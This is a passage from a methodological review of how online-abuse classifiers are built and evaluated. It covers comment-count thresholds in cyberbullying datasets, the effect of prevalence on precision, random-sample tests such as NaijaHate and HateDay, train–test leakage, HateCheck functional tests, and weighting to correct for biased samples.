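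Popularity may also change what the labels mean. Hosseinmardi and colleagues observe that popular accounts attract a lot of criticism in their comments. Many strangers criticising a singer can look much like a group targeting one person, although the singer may have more power than any of them.

The threads in the detection study were also more concentrated between 15 and 50 comments than those in the full collection. This is partly because the selected set excludes threads with fewer than 15 comments. But the two sets looked similar above 50 comments, which suggests that the most negative threads tended to be moderately long. The cut-off may therefore fall in a range where heavily negative threads are common, though we can't tell whether they were just as common below it. Very short threads also meet a percentage threshold easily, since one hostile comment out of two makes a thread 50% negative.

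1,203 sessions met the detection study's rules, but only 998 were still available when the researchers returned to collect the images. The other 17% had been deleted or made private. Some account owners may have removed posts because of the comments, so the missing sessions may include some of the bullying the researchers were looking for.

### The same number on Vine

Rafiq applied the 15-comment minimum to Vine, a network for six-second videos. The rule cut about 652,000 sessions to about 436,000, removing a third of them before anyone considered their content. Rafiq justified it partly by saying that few Vine posts had under 15 comments, which is hard to reconcile with losing a third of the sessions. Rafiq also gave the usual reason that labellers needed enough comments to assess repetition.

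The collection already leaned towards popular accounts because Rafiq started with one user, collected everyone that user followed, and repeated this for each new account. Celebrities have many followers, so this method often reaches them. The same minimum number of comments would probably have excluded more than a third of a random sample of Vine posts.

The same minimum can select different kinds of posts on different platforms, because 15 comments may be ordinary on one network and exceptional on another. If two teams both require 15, one may keep most of its platform's posts while the other keeps only the most popular ones.

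Rafiq then chose 969 sessions for labelling, each from a different user and spread over different levels of profanity. This gave the dataset a wider range of people, but with only one labelled session per account, the data can't show bullying that continues from one video to the next.

### Active users on Twitter

Chatzakou and colleagues adapted the Instagram threshold to Twitter, where they labelled users instead of posts. They collected a million random tweets and 650,000 tweets with hashtags linked to hate and bullying, most of them found through #GamerGate, the tag of a harassment campaign around video games. They removed users who had tweeted fewer than five times in three months. The paper doesn't make clear whether this meant all of a user's tweets or only those in the collection. Counting only collected tweets would be far stricter, because the collection came from a 1% stream of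 Twitter's traffic.

They grouped each remaining user's tweets into sessions, starting a new one after a gap of more than eight hours. They dropped sessions with fewer than five tweets and split those with more than ten into batches.

Unlike the Instagram researchers, the Twitter researchers tested how much text labellers needed. They ran three trials, each with 100 workers, using batches of exactly five tweets, five to ten, and five to 20. Workers agreed most on batches of five to ten. More context doesn't always help, perhaps because people lose track of a long series of tweets. Agreement doesn't guarantee correct labels, though. On test batches that the researchers had already labelled, workers identified bullies correctly only 54% of the time.

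The activity rule may have removed some of the people the study was looking for. Chatzakou and colleagues report that bullies post less than normal users. If so, dropping inactive users removes a larger share of bullies than of normal users, including anyone who opens an account just to send a few messages to one victim.

In the final labels, 4.5% of users were bullies and 3.4% were aggressors. Chatzakou and colleagues consider the data a representative sample of abusive content because the combined share of about 8% resembles figures from earlier work, one of which is a rate of cheating. This resemblance is weak evidence that 8% of Twitter users are bullies or aggressors, because half the batches they prepared came from the tweets with hateful hashtags, and they had already removed the least active users.

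The Twitter sessions also capture a different kind of repetition from the Instagram sessions. An Instagram session contains comments from many people under one post, while a Twitter session contains one person's tweets. If six classmates each send a girl one nasty tweet, none of their sessions shows repetition, even if all six are very active. An Instagram session would include all six messages if the thread were long enough to enter the dataset.

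### Accounts with few commenters

Someone whose posts get about five comments each won't appear in a dataset with a 15-comment minimum. As with a keyword search, labelling more sessions under the same rule won't change that.

Rafiq's thesis gives some idea of which users a minimum number of comments excludes. It describes BullyAlert, an Android app that lets parents and other guardians monitor a child's public Instagram account. About 100 guardians had downloaded it. Almost 80% of the accounts they monitored had shared fewer than 100 posts, and those posts received far fewer likes and comments than posts in an earlier sample of Instagram users. Rafiq stresses that the data are too few for firm conclusions, and parents who install such an app may not be typical. Still, a tool for families has to handle accounts like these.

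The app started with a classifier developed on the labelled Vine sessions, so the classifier moved to a new platform and from long threads to short ones at the same time. If it performed badly, nobody could tell from the app alone how much of that was due to the change of platform. Rafiq had not yet collected enough feedback from guardians to measure the classifier's performance.

The classifier would probably work less well on short threads. It was a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a learned weight and adds the results. Several of its features were totals, including the number of negative comments and the number of negative words. If all five comments on a girl's photo insult her, her total of negative comments is five, the same as for a celebrity whose photo has five insults among 200 comments.

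The classifier also used the total sentiment of the comments, which would help distinguish the two cases. But it learned how to weight these totals from threads with at least 15 comments. Replacing the totals with averages might help, although an average over two or three comments is unstable.

### Forecasting from threads that are known to grow

A threshold causes a different problem when the aim is to catch bullying early. In the prediction study, Hosseinmardi and colleagues tried to forecast it from what was known when a user posted an image, and then added the first few comments:

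| Information used | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image, caption, time of posting, account details | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| The same, plus the first 5 comments | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| The same, plus the first 10 comments | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| The same, plus the first 15 comments | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

In these results, five comments bring half of the improvement that 15 do, but every thread in the test had already met the minimum length. A moderator who reads the fifth comment on a new post doesn't know whether the thread will get that long.

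Hosseinmardi and colleagues recognised this problem for swearing. They added sessions without profanity because a forecast made when an image is posted can't depend on words that people haven't written yet. The same reasoning applies to the number of comments, but they still required a minimum.

An example shows how much this could matter. Take 1,000 threads like those in the test, 18% of them bullying, and use the scores for five comments. Now suppose that for every thread that grows to 15 comments, four others stop somewhere between five and 14, and that 2% of those are bullying. If the classifier catches the same share of bullying and wrongly flags the same share of harmless threads in both groups, the counts are:

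| Threads | Number | Bullying | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach 15 comments | 1,000 | 180 | 130 | 58 | 0.69 |
| Stop earlier | 4,000 | 80 | 58 | 278 | 0.17 |
| All | 5,000 | 260 | 188 | 336 | 0.36 |

The 4,000 and the 2% are invented, and the true figures could make the fall in precision smaller or larger. The published test can't measure the fall because it contains no threads from the second row.

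Rafiq's alert system for Vine has a similar limitation. It processed comments in batches of ten and gave the best results when it waited for two positive decisions before raising an alert. Waiting for the second decision increased precision from 0.68 to 0.71 and left recall at 0.71. With full batches, two decisions require 20 comments. That delay is acceptable on a busy thread, but an account whose photos get six comments each would never trigger an alert.

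An earlier version of the system stopped checking threads once they looked harmless, and its recall was only 58%. Rafiq explains that a thread can begin normally and turn into bullying later. Early comments are therefore an unreliable guide to whether a thread will involve bullying, even on threads that do grow.

Rafiq also proposes saving computing power by no longer checking posts that go 500 hours without a first comment, because very few of the bullying sessions started that slowly. But all those sessions eventually reached 15 comments. Posts that attract only a few comments might follow a different timetable, so a system that is supposed to monitor everyone could miss bullying on them.

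### Later models on the same sessions

Yi and Zubiaga found that researchers had tested most session-based models on the Instagram and Vine datasets. A newer model that uses these datasets is still trained and tested only on sessions that have the minimum number of comments.

In *Unsupervised Cyberbullying Detection via Time-Informed Gaussian Mixture Model*, Cheng, Shu and colleagues (2020) trained a model without labels, partly because labels may become outdated as language changes. The model groups sessions by their text, the users' social connections and other features, while also learning to predict the time between comments. They tested it on Instagram and Vine. Training without labels avoids the cost of labelling and some of the labellers' mistakes, but the model still learns normal comment timing from sessions selected for their length.

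Ge, Cheng and Liu (2021), in *Improving Cyberbullying Detection with User Interaction*, built a model that connects every pair of comments in a session, based on how similar they are in topic and how close they are in time. A session of 15 comments has 105 pairs, while a session of three has only three. The model may work well on long sessions because they contain so many pairs, and may have little information to use in short ones.

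Ge and colleagues also give the model each commenter's earlier comments from other sessions, which could help it detect repetition across posts. But they use these comments to represent the commenter's personality and writing style, not to check whether the commenter has attacked the same target before. A version that matched commenters to targets across posts could look for the kind of bullying the six classmates commit.

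Yi and Zubiaga ran their own comparison on the two datasets, including general language models fine-tuned on the sessions. RoBERTa, an improved relative of BERT, had a macro-F1 of 0.85 on Instagram and 0.89 on Vine. T5, another pre-trained model, scored 0.79 and 0.94. Yi and Zubiaga took high average scores across the two datasets as a sign that a model generalises well. But they tested on a held-out fifth of the sessions, and a good average on such splits shows that a method can learn either dataset, not that a classifier trained on Instagram works on Vine. The Vine test would contain only about 194 sessions, roughly 60 of them bullying, so differences of a few points mean little.

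The two datasets would be a good pair for measuring transfer loss because one team collected both, required the same minimum number of comments, and gave labellers nearly identical instructions. This removes several differences that usually confound such comparisons. The profanity rules still differ, and the result would apply only to long threads on public accounts.

### How to test a lower minimum

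Hosseinmardi and colleagues did not compare different minimums in either Instagram study. Chatzakou and colleagues varied the number of tweets, but they measured how well workers agreed rather than how well a classifier performed. The closest test is the forecast from five comments, which shortens the classifier's input but not the threads themselves.

A direct test would start with a random sample of public posts from each of several comment-count bands, such as 1 to 4, 5 to 14, 15 to 49, and 50 or more. Researchers would use no profanity rule. They would save comments as they arrived and wait until most threads had stopped growing before sorting them into bands.

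An experiment could test the argument for thresholds with two groups of labellers. One group would see only the thread, and the other would also see the comments on the account's previous ten posts. Both could answer "can't tell". If the argument is right, the first group should often give that answer for short threads. If the second group gives it much less often, the problem is that labellers saw one post at a time, and requiring a minimum number of comments is the wrong remedy.

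A third group would see long threads cut to their first five comments. Comparing the shortened threads with threads that had only five comments would separate the effect of having less to read from the effect of having different kinds of accounts.

The team would then train classifiers on equally large sets with minimums of one, five and 15 comments, and test them all on the same held-out posts. It should report precision and recall for each band of thread length, since an overall score could hide a failure on short threads. If the classifier trained with a minimum of 15 did as well on short threads as the others, the threshold would be a harmless way to save money.

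To measure recall in one band to within about 10 percentage points, the team needs roughly 100 bullying sessions in its test set. If 2% of short threads are bullying, the team would have to label 5,000 short threads to find that many. At the 36 cents per item that Ziems and colleagues paid for Twitter threads, this would cost about $1,800 per band for one group of labellers. The short bands might cost less, because a thread of four comments takes far less time to read than an Instagram session of 64.

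## How the make-up of a test set changes the score

An enriched test set has a much higher share of abuse than the platform, and its harmless posts may be unusual. Either difference can change a classifier's score, even if the classifier and the definition of abuse stay the same.

### Precision and prevalence

Let π be the prevalence of abuse, *r* the classifier's recall and *f* its false-positive rate. Out of *N* posts, π*N* are abusive, and the classifier flags *r*π*N* of them. The other (1 − π)*N* are harmless, and it flags *f*(1 − π)*N* of those. Dividing the first count by the total gives the precision, and *N* cancels out:

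precision = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*)

Suppose a classifier flags 80% of abusive posts and 5% of non-abusive ones. In a test set where 30% of posts are abusive, its precision (the share of flagged posts that are abusive) is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.035), or 87%. On a platform where 1% of posts are abusive, its precision is 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.0495), or 14%.

Some other metrics also change with prevalence:

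| Metric | 30% abusive | 1% abusive |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| False-positive rate | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Precision | 0.873 | 0.139 |
| F1 for abuse | 0.835 | 0.237 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.884 | 0.605 |
| Accuracy | 0.905 | 0.949 |

Accuracy rises while precision falls sharply, because nearly all posts are now harmless and the classifier labels 95% of them correctly. AUC stays the same because it is the chance that the classifier scores a random abusive post above a random harmless one. That makes AUC useful for comparing test sets, but a high AUC does not mean that most flagged posts are abusive. To reach 50% precision at 1% prevalence with the same recall, this classifier would need a false-positive rate of about 0.8%.

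### Why the false-positive rate changes too

The formula can estimate precision on a platform from the platform's prevalence and the values of *r* and *f* measured on an enriched test set. The estimate is reliable only if the harmless posts in the test set are like those on the platform.

A hate speech classifier might wrongly flag 1% of neutral posts and 30% of posts that are rude but not hateful. If 2% of a platform's harmless posts are rude, *f*, the share of harmless posts wrongly flagged, is about 1.6%. If a search for swear words produces a test set in which half the harmless posts are rude, *f* is 15.5%. At 1% prevalence and a recall of 0.8, the estimated precision would be 5% using the test set's *f*, but the actual precision on the platform would be 34%.

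The error can also go the other way when a test set lacks the harmless posts that confuse a classifier. *NAIJAHATE* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues, 2024) found that a classifier trained on American posts gave very high hate scores to tweets with a Hausa phrase meaning "How are you". One of the words is spelled like an antisemitic slur in American English. A test set of American posts would rarely include the phrase, so it would make *f* look lower than it is in Nigeria.

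### A random sample of Nigerian tweets

NaijaHate is a dataset of tweets by people whose profiles gave a location in Nigeria. Tonneau and colleagues chose about 4,000 of the tweets for training, some with keywords and others through repeated rounds of labelling tweets that a classifier had scored highly. More than a quarter of the training tweets were hateful.

They then tested classifiers on three sets. The first was a held-out tenth of the training collection. The second contained 1,965 tweets that the classifiers had scored highly, half of them hateful. The third was a random sample of 29,999 tweets, of which 49 (0.16%) were hateful.

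The metric was average precision, which summarises precision over all thresholds. A classifier scores 100% if it ranks every hateful tweet above every other tweet, and a random ranking scores roughly the percentage of tweets that are hateful.

| Classifier | Held-out tweets | High-scoring tweets | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTweet, trained on NaijaHate | 83.6% | 88.5% | 34.0% |
| NaijaXLM-T, trained on NaijaHate | 83.4% | 89.3% | 33.7% |
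| HateBERT, trained on NaijaHate | 67.8% | 78.6% | 7.6% |
| Perspective | – | 60.2% | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | – | 60.3% | 3.1% |

BERTweet is an encoder pretrained on English tweets. NaijaXLM-T is an encoder whose pretraining also included 2.2 billion Nigerian tweets, and HateBERT is an encoder pretrained on abusive social media posts. All three were then fine-tuned on the NaijaHate training tweets.

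Tonneau and colleagues conclude that the usual tests greatly overestimate performance in real use. That is right if performance means the share of flagged tweets that are hateful. But the fall from 88.5% to 34.0% doesn't show that BERTweet is worse at recognising hate among random tweets. A random ranking would get about 50% on the high-scoring tweets and 0.16% on the random ones, so 34.0% is over 200 times the score expected by chance.

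Estimates based on 49 hateful tweets are also very uncertain. A recall of 60% measured on them has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and the prevalence could plausibly be anywhere from 0.12% to 0.22%. The gap between BERTweet and NaijaXLM-T is far too small to show which model is better.

No threshold gave NaijaXLM-T both precision and recall above 50%, so Tonneau and colleagues rejected automatic removal and looked at human review. Moderators who read the highest-scoring 1% of tweets would find 60% of the hateful ones. That 1% is about 9,200 tweets a day, which a small team could manage, and roughly one in ten would be hateful. Reading 10% would raise recall only to 76%, and that gain comes from about eight tweets in the sample. The researchers concluded that finding a large share of hate this way would be too expensive for large communities.

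### One day on Twitter

Several of the same researchers then ran a larger test in *HATEDAY* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024). They started from all 375 million tweets posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022. After leaving out retweets, they drew 20,000 tweets at random for each of eight languages and each of four countries where English is the main language on Twitter: the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya. Three people labelled each tweet. On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful.

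The HateDay study tested up to five of the most downloaded open-source classifiers for each language or country, Perspective's score for identity attacks, and two small language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Aya 23 8B. It compared their results on HateDay with those on existing academic datasets and on HateCheck, a set of test sentences written by researchers. Average precision across the models was 40% on the academic data, 87% on HateCheck and 9% on HateDay.

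Perspective was the best or nearly the best in every language:

| Language | Academic datasets | HateCheck | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 18.7% | 89.6% | 10.2% |
| English | 52.9% or 58.9% | 95.1% | 10.1% |
| French | 40.1% | 96.9% | 37.7% |
| German | 53.6% | 96.0% | 18.8% |
| Indonesian | 65.5% | – | 11.1% |
| Portuguese | 30.9% | 94.6% | 14.5% |
| Spanish | 50.9% | 96.0% | 34.1% |
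| Turkish | 31.4% | – | 6.5% |

The paper gives both English figures for academic data. HateCheck does not cover Indonesian or Turkish, and Perspective does not officially support Turkish.

As with NaijaHate, the lower prevalence of hate would by itself produce much of the fall in scores. In French, however, Perspective scored almost as well on random tweets as on academic data, even though hate is much rarer in the random tweets.

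But Tonneau and colleagues also found that, on average, about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample were offensive but not hateful. Other false alarms quoted hate speech to discuss it, or were replies that nobody could judge without the rest of the conversation. Among the hateful tweets that classifiers missed, attacks on political groups and on people's gender were unusually common.

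The researchers suggest that classifiers do better where academic datasets cover the same targets as real hate. This overlap had a correlation of 0.76 with average precision, while the amount of labelled data had no significant correlation with it. The idea is plausible, but the correlation is based on only 12 languages and countries, and average precision also depends on prevalence. India had the highest average precision (42.9%) and the most hateful tweets (430), while Kenya had one of the lowest (9.1%) and the fewest hateful tweets (31). Differences in prevalence may therefore account for some of the correlation.

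HateDay's results for human review were less encouraging than NaijaHate's. Reviewers who read 1% of tweets would find only 20% to 40% of the hate in most languages and countries. To find more than 80%, they would have to read at least 10% of all tweets, which in English is 5.1 million a day. The researchers concluded that automatic moderation with public models is too error-prone, and doubted that human review on this scale is feasible.

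### A revised view of human review

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much of the same team, reached a more hopeful conclusion. The team labelled 540,000 tweets from the same day, this time following Twitter's own policy, which does not protect political groups. Average prevalence across the eight languages was 0.29%. In German, where political hate had made up about two-thirds of the total in HateDay, prevalence fell from 1.0% to about 0.25%, and Perspective's average precision fell from 18.8% to 12%.

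They also tested GPT-5.1, a much stronger language model than those in HateDay. Given a definition of hate speech, it found a large share of the hate, but with very low precision. Newer models may do better.

Perspective still ranked hateful tweets well, with about half of them in the top-scoring 3.2% of tweets. Tonneau and colleagues simulated a system in which moderators read tweets in order of a combined measure of hate score and engagement. Three people reviewed each tweet, at a rate of 100 tweets an hour. Preventing 80% of engagement with hateful tweets would cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue for English and 7.9% for all eight languages. The maximum fine under the UK's Online Safety Act is 10% of annual revenue.

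The conclusion changed mainly because the researchers now counted engagement instead of tweets. Two-thirds of hateful tweets had no likes, replies, retweets or quotes within ten minutes, and 11% of hateful tweets accounted for 80% of the engagement. Finding 80% of the hateful tweets themselves would cost 16.6% of revenue.

Engagement may be a reasonable measure of how many people see hate speech, but it is a poor measure of harm in harassment. A threat sent to one person can frighten them even if it gets no likes. The researchers point out that a sample weighted by engagement cannot include tweets with no engagement, so they used the random sample whenever they counted tweets.

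### When test data leak into training

A classifier's score can also be too high because of leakage, which means that some information in the test set was also available in training. If copies of one post are in both sets, the classifier can reproduce the label it memorised. If one person's posts are in both, it can predict the label from features that identify the author.

*Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* (Arango, Pérez and Poblete, 2019) re-examined two systems that had reported the best results on Twitter hate speech. Both used the Waseem and Hovy tweets and reported an F1 of 93% or 94%. Arango and colleagues reproduced these scores with the original code and found a different kind of leakage in each system.

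Badjatiya and colleagues (2017) built their system in two stages. First, a neural network used the tweets' labels to learn to represent each word as a list of numbers. A second program then averaged the numbers for the words in a tweet and classified the tweet from that average. The second stage kept training and test tweets apart, but the first had already used all the tweets and their labels, including those in the test set. Yin and Zubiaga report that Gröndahl and colleagues had earlier failed to reproduce the system's results.

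Agrawal and Awekar (2018) used oversampling, which means repeating examples of a rare class to give them more weight in training. They included each racist or sexist tweet three times. Oversampling is normal for training data, but they made the copies before splitting the data into training and test sets.

If 15% of the data goes into the test set, a hateful tweet in that set has about a 2% chance (0.15 × 0.15) that both of its other copies are there too. So about 98% of the hateful test items have an identical copy in the training set, and a program that flagged only the hateful tweets it had memorised in training would have a recall of about 98%. Arango and colleagues give a figure of 38%, but that is the chance that an original tweet has copies in both sets. Most of the remaining tweets have all three copies in training and are never tested, so the 38% greatly understates how much memorising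 would help.

Arango and colleagues corrected both mistakes and ran the systems again:

| System | Macro-F1 as published | Macro-F1 corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Badjatiya and colleagues | 93.1% | 73.1% |
| Agrawal and Awekar | 94.5% | 79.6% |

Even the corrected scores could be inflated because the data has so few authors. Arango and colleagues recovered 14,949 of the tweets. Eight people had written all the racist ones, and one of them had written 96%. Another person had written 44% of the sexist tweets. The researchers calculated that a program that only recognised these two people would have an F1 of 87%.

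They then split the data so that nobody's tweets were in both the training and test sets. Macro-F1 fell to 43.9% for the first system and 34.9% for the second, which found less than 4% of the hateful tweets. These scores are for two classes, hateful or not, while the earlier ones are for three, so the size of the fall is approximate. Separating the authors also changes what the tweets are about, so some of the fall may come from new topics rather than new authors.

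Both systems found only about 13% of the hateful tweets in a separate set of 9,000 tweets from a 2019 competition on detecting hate against immigrants and women. Arango and colleagues tried to fix this by allowing at most 250 tweets per person in each class and adding hateful tweets from Davidson's dataset. F1 for hate on the competition tweets then rose from 21.1% to 52.8% for the first system and from 21.6% to 62.3% for the second.

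They took this as evidence that a wider range of authors helps a classifier generalise. But 42% of the competition tweets are hateful, so flagging every tweet would give an F1 of about 59%. One retrained system did worse than that, and the other did only slightly better. Much of the gain came from flagging more tweets. Every tweet added to the new training set from Davidson's data was hateful, so a classifier could also take a shortcut by learning to recognise which dataset a tweet came from.

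### Functional tests

A functional test checks whether a classifier can handle one kind of text. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built the 29 functional tests in *HateCheck* from earlier research and interviews with staff at 16 organisations, most of which monitor online hate. The tests contain 3,728 short English texts, mostly made by putting the names of seven protected groups into templates. Eighteen tests cover types of hate, such as threats and misspelled insults. The other 11 cover harmless texts that look like hate, such as "I love immigrants", which is paired with "I hate immigrants".

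The results for Perspective and another commercial service, SiftNinja, show how specific the weaknesses can be:

| Test | Correct label | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct threats | Hateful | 100.0% | 4.5% |
| Hate expressed with a slur | Hateful | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Slurs reclaimed by the group they target | Harmless | 28.4% | 18.5% |
| Negated hate ("No [group] deserves to die") | Harmless | 3.8% | 96.2% |
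| Quoting hate to condemn it | Harmless | 15.6% | 79.8% |

Perspective flagged every threat, but it also wrongly flagged nearly every sentence that rejected one. SiftNinja scored much better on negated hate only because it flagged very little text overall.

A random sample would rarely reveal this. The 49 hateful tweets in NaijaHate may include no examples of some types of hate, and a sample of ordinary tweets may contain very few that quote hate to condemn it, whereas HateCheck has 173 such texts. Each harmless text in HateCheck differs only slightly from a hateful one, so a mistake gives a good idea of what confused the classifier.

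A HateCheck score does not estimate how accurate a classifier will be in use. Röttger and colleagues decided how many texts to write for each test, so the overall score depends on their choices. If they had written twice as many sentences with reclaimed slurs, Perspective's accuracy would have been lower. They also left out humour and anything that needs context, and removed texts on which their labellers disagreed, although real posts are often ambiguous.

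Hateful texts are also much more common in HateCheck than on a platform. They make up about 69% of the test set, so even a random ranking would have an average precision of about 69%. This is why Perspective can score 95.1% on HateCheck but 10.1% on random English tweets.

Scores in different languages are also hard to compare because the tests differ. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which HateDay used outside English, has 27 tests in most of its ten languages. It leaves out the tests for reclaimed slurs and for harmless words that look like slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents. Those are among the tests on which Perspective did poorly in English.

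### Do enriched tests still pick the best classifier?

Someone choosing between classifiers might not care that every score is too high, as long as the best classifier still comes first. This is sometimes a reasonable defence of enriched test sets.

If classifier A has a higher recall and a lower false-positive rate than classifier B, and these rates are the same on the platform as in the test, A has the better precision and F1 at any prevalence. But if A finds more abuse and also makes more false alarms, the order can reverse:

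| Classifier | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 at 30% prevalence | F1 at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

A team using the enriched test would choose A, although B would perform much better on the platform. Raising A's threshold might close the gap, but the team would have no reason to try this if it looked only at the score on the enriched test.

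Classifiers are most likely to keep the same ranking across test sets when they were trained on the same labelled posts, since none then has a special advantage on the test. Tonneau and colleagues fine-tuned 13 models on NaijaHate's training tweets and tested them on held-out tweets and on random tweets. The two rankings matched except for a tie and a swap between two models with nearly equal scores.

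The ranking did not hold for the Spanish classifiers in HateDay, which came from different developers. The figures are average precision, with 95% confidence intervals for the random tweets:

| Classifier | Academic datasets | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|
| robertuito-hate-speech | 72.6% | 8.2% ± 1.6 |
| dehatebert-mono-spanish | 60.3% | 3.3% ± 1.0 |
| chilean-spanish-hate-speech | 54.9% | 11.6% ± 3.3 |
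| Perspective | 50.9% | 34.1% ± 6.2 |

Perspective came last on the academic data and first by a wide margin on random tweets. Tonneau and colleagues think this is because its developers designed it to work on unfamiliar posts. Leakage may also have contributed, since the academic test was a random tenth of the existing Spanish hate speech datasets combined, and any classifier trained on one of those datasets had probably already seen some of the test posts.

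Functional tests can also rank classifiers in the wrong order. On the English version of HateCheck, an open-source classifier from Facebook had an average precision of 98.7%, ahead of Perspective's 95.1%. On random English tweets, it had 4.2%, less than half of Perspective's 10.1%.

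## Estimating accuracy and prevalence from a biased sample

An enriched sample is not representative of its platform, but a team that recorded how it drew the sample can often correct for the bias without labelling more data.

### Weighting by inclusion probability

Suppose a team labels one in ten of the posts that contain a swear word and one in 1,000 of the rest. Each labelled post with a swear word stands for ten posts on the platform, and each labelled post without one stands for 1,000. These weights are the inverse of the inclusion probability, the chance that a post enters the sample. To estimate the number of abusive posts on the platform, the team adds up the weights of the abusive posts in its sample. To estimate a classifier's recall, it adds up the weights of the abusive posts that the classifier flagged and divides by the total weight of all the abusive posts in the sample.

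The estimated number of abusive posts is right on average over many samples if the team knows every post's inclusion probability and none is zero.

Many teams divide the population into groups, called strata, and draw at random within each. All the items in a stratum then have the same weight. Let *N* be the size of the population, *N_h* the size of stratum *h*, *n_h* the number of items labelled in it, and *p_h* the share of those that are abusive. Summing over the strata gives:

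estimated prevalence = Σ (*N_h* / *N*) × *p_h*

variance = Σ (*N_h* / *N*)² × (1 − *n_h* / *N_h*) × *p_h*(1 − *p_h*) / (*n_h* − 1)

The standard error is the square root of the variance, and the 95% margin of error is about twice the standard error. The factor (1 − *n_h* / *N_h*) is zero for a fully labelled stratum because there is nothing left to estimate.

### The Vine sessions

The labelled Vine sessions are a good example because Rafiq reports the size of every stratum. After applying the 15-comment minimum, Rafiq sorted the remaining 435,876 sessions into six bins by the share of comments that contained a profane word, then drew 170 sessions from each of the first five bins and took all 119 in the last:

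| Comments with profanity | Sessions | Labelled | Weight | Share bullying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 385,863 | 170 | 2,270 | 5% |
| 11–20% | 40,975 | 170 | 241 | 12% |
| 21–30% | 6,991 | 170 | 41 | 28% |
| 31–40% | 1,562 | 170 | 9 | 38% |
| 41–50% | 366 | 170 | 2 | 43% |
| 51–100% | 119 | 119 | 1 | 54% |

About 29% of the labelled sessions contain bullying. Weighting brings the estimate for all 435,876 sessions down to 6.2%, because the lowest bin holds 89% of the sessions but only 18% of the sample.

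The standard error is 1.5 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 3% to 9%. The lowest bin contributes 97% of the variance. Its rate of 5% comes from only eight or nine bullying sessions. One more bullying session in that bin would raise the overall estimate by half a percentage point, compared with about 0.0005 points for one more in the 41–50% bin.

A simple random sample of 969 sessions would have had a standard error of about 0.8 points. Rafiq's 969 labels give an estimate of prevalence about as precise as 257 random labels would. But Rafiq wanted to train a classifier, and the design worked well for that because it produced about 280 bullying sessions, while a random sample would have produced about 60.

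A team that mainly wants to estimate prevalence could use Neyman allocation, which samples each stratum in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its labels. On Vine, that would put about 800 of the 969 labels in the bin with the least profanity. The standard error would be 0.75 points, barely lower than that of a simple random sample, because most of the bullying is in that bin.

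Weighting can also change a classifier's measured recall substantially. Suppose the sample has nine bullying sessions in the lowest bin, and a classifier detects three of them and 90% of the bullying sessions in the other bins. Its unweighted recall is 88%, but its weighted recall is 49%. If it detected six of the nine, its unweighted recall would rise to 89% and its weighted recall to 73%. The weighted figure is fairer, but it depends heavily on three sessions.

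These weights are also slightly uncertain. If Rafiq enforced the one-session-per-user limit during the draw, sessions by prolific users were less likely to be selected than others in the same bin.

### Correcting for a classifier's mistakes

A cheaper way to estimate prevalence is to run a classifier on every post and count the flags. The count is usually wrong because it includes false alarms and leaves out abuse the classifier missed. But if the team knows the classifier's error rates, it can correct the count.

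As before, *r* is the recall, *f* the false-positive rate and π the prevalence. If *q* is the share of posts flagged, then:

*q* = *r*π + *f*(1 − π)

Solving for π gives:

π = (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

If a classifier flags 6% of posts and has a recall of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 5%, the estimated prevalence is 0.01 / 0.75, or 1.3%. Small changes in *f* alter the answer a lot:

| False-positive rate | Estimated prevalence |
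|---|---|
| 4% | 2.6% |
| 5% | 1.3% |
| 5.5% | 0.7% |
| 6% | 0% |

If the false positive rate is above 6%, the estimate is negative. Errors in recall matter much less here. Changing *r* from 0.8 to 0.7 or 0.9 only moves the estimate to 1.5% or 1.2%, respectively.

Even slightly wrong error rates from another platform can ruin an estimate, and some are very wrong. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. A team that measured recall on English posts and used it for Hindi could miss most of the abuse.

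The team could measure *f* on its own platform instead, but it would need about 7,300 labelled harmless posts to estimate a false-positive rate of 5% to within half a percentage point. Even then, the estimate of prevalence would have a margin of error of about 0.7 points. If the team found those harmless posts by labelling a random sample, it could estimate prevalence directly from the share of abusive posts in that sample, with a margin of less than 0.3 points. The correction is more useful when a team can measure the error rates once and reuse them, for example to follow one platform from week to week.

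### Borrowing labels from another platform

A team with no labels from its target platform has to assume that something about the source's labelled data also holds on the target.

Importance weighting assumes covariate shift, meaning that a given text is equally likely to be abusive on both platforms. Each labelled source post gets the weight P_target(*x*) / P_source(*x*), which is above 1 if the text is more common on the target platform. A team that drew the sample itself, and so knows how it differs from the population, can weight by inclusion probability for the same purpose.

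For example, suppose 10% of the harmless posts on the source are about sport, compared with half on the target. A classifier wrongly flags 20% of harmless sports posts and 2% of the others, so its false-positive rate on the source is 3.8%. Giving the sports posts a weight of 5 and the others a weight of about 0.56 produces an estimate of 11% for the target. The weighting reduces precision, so 1,000 labelled posts with these weights are only about as informative as 360 equally weighted ones.

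In practice, nobody knows how common each text is, so a team can train a second classifier to tell source posts from target posts and turn its scores into weights. This requires posts from the target but no labels for them. If the second classifier separates the platforms almost perfectly, perhaps because only Wikipedia editors discuss page templates, most source posts get a weight near zero and the result depends on the few with larger weights.

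Label-shift correction assumes instead that only the prevalence differs. Recall and the false-positive rate then stay the same, so the team can put the source's error rates into the formula for π. Once it has an estimate of the target's prevalence, it can also correct the classifier's probabilities:

new odds = old odds × target odds of abuse / source odds of abuse

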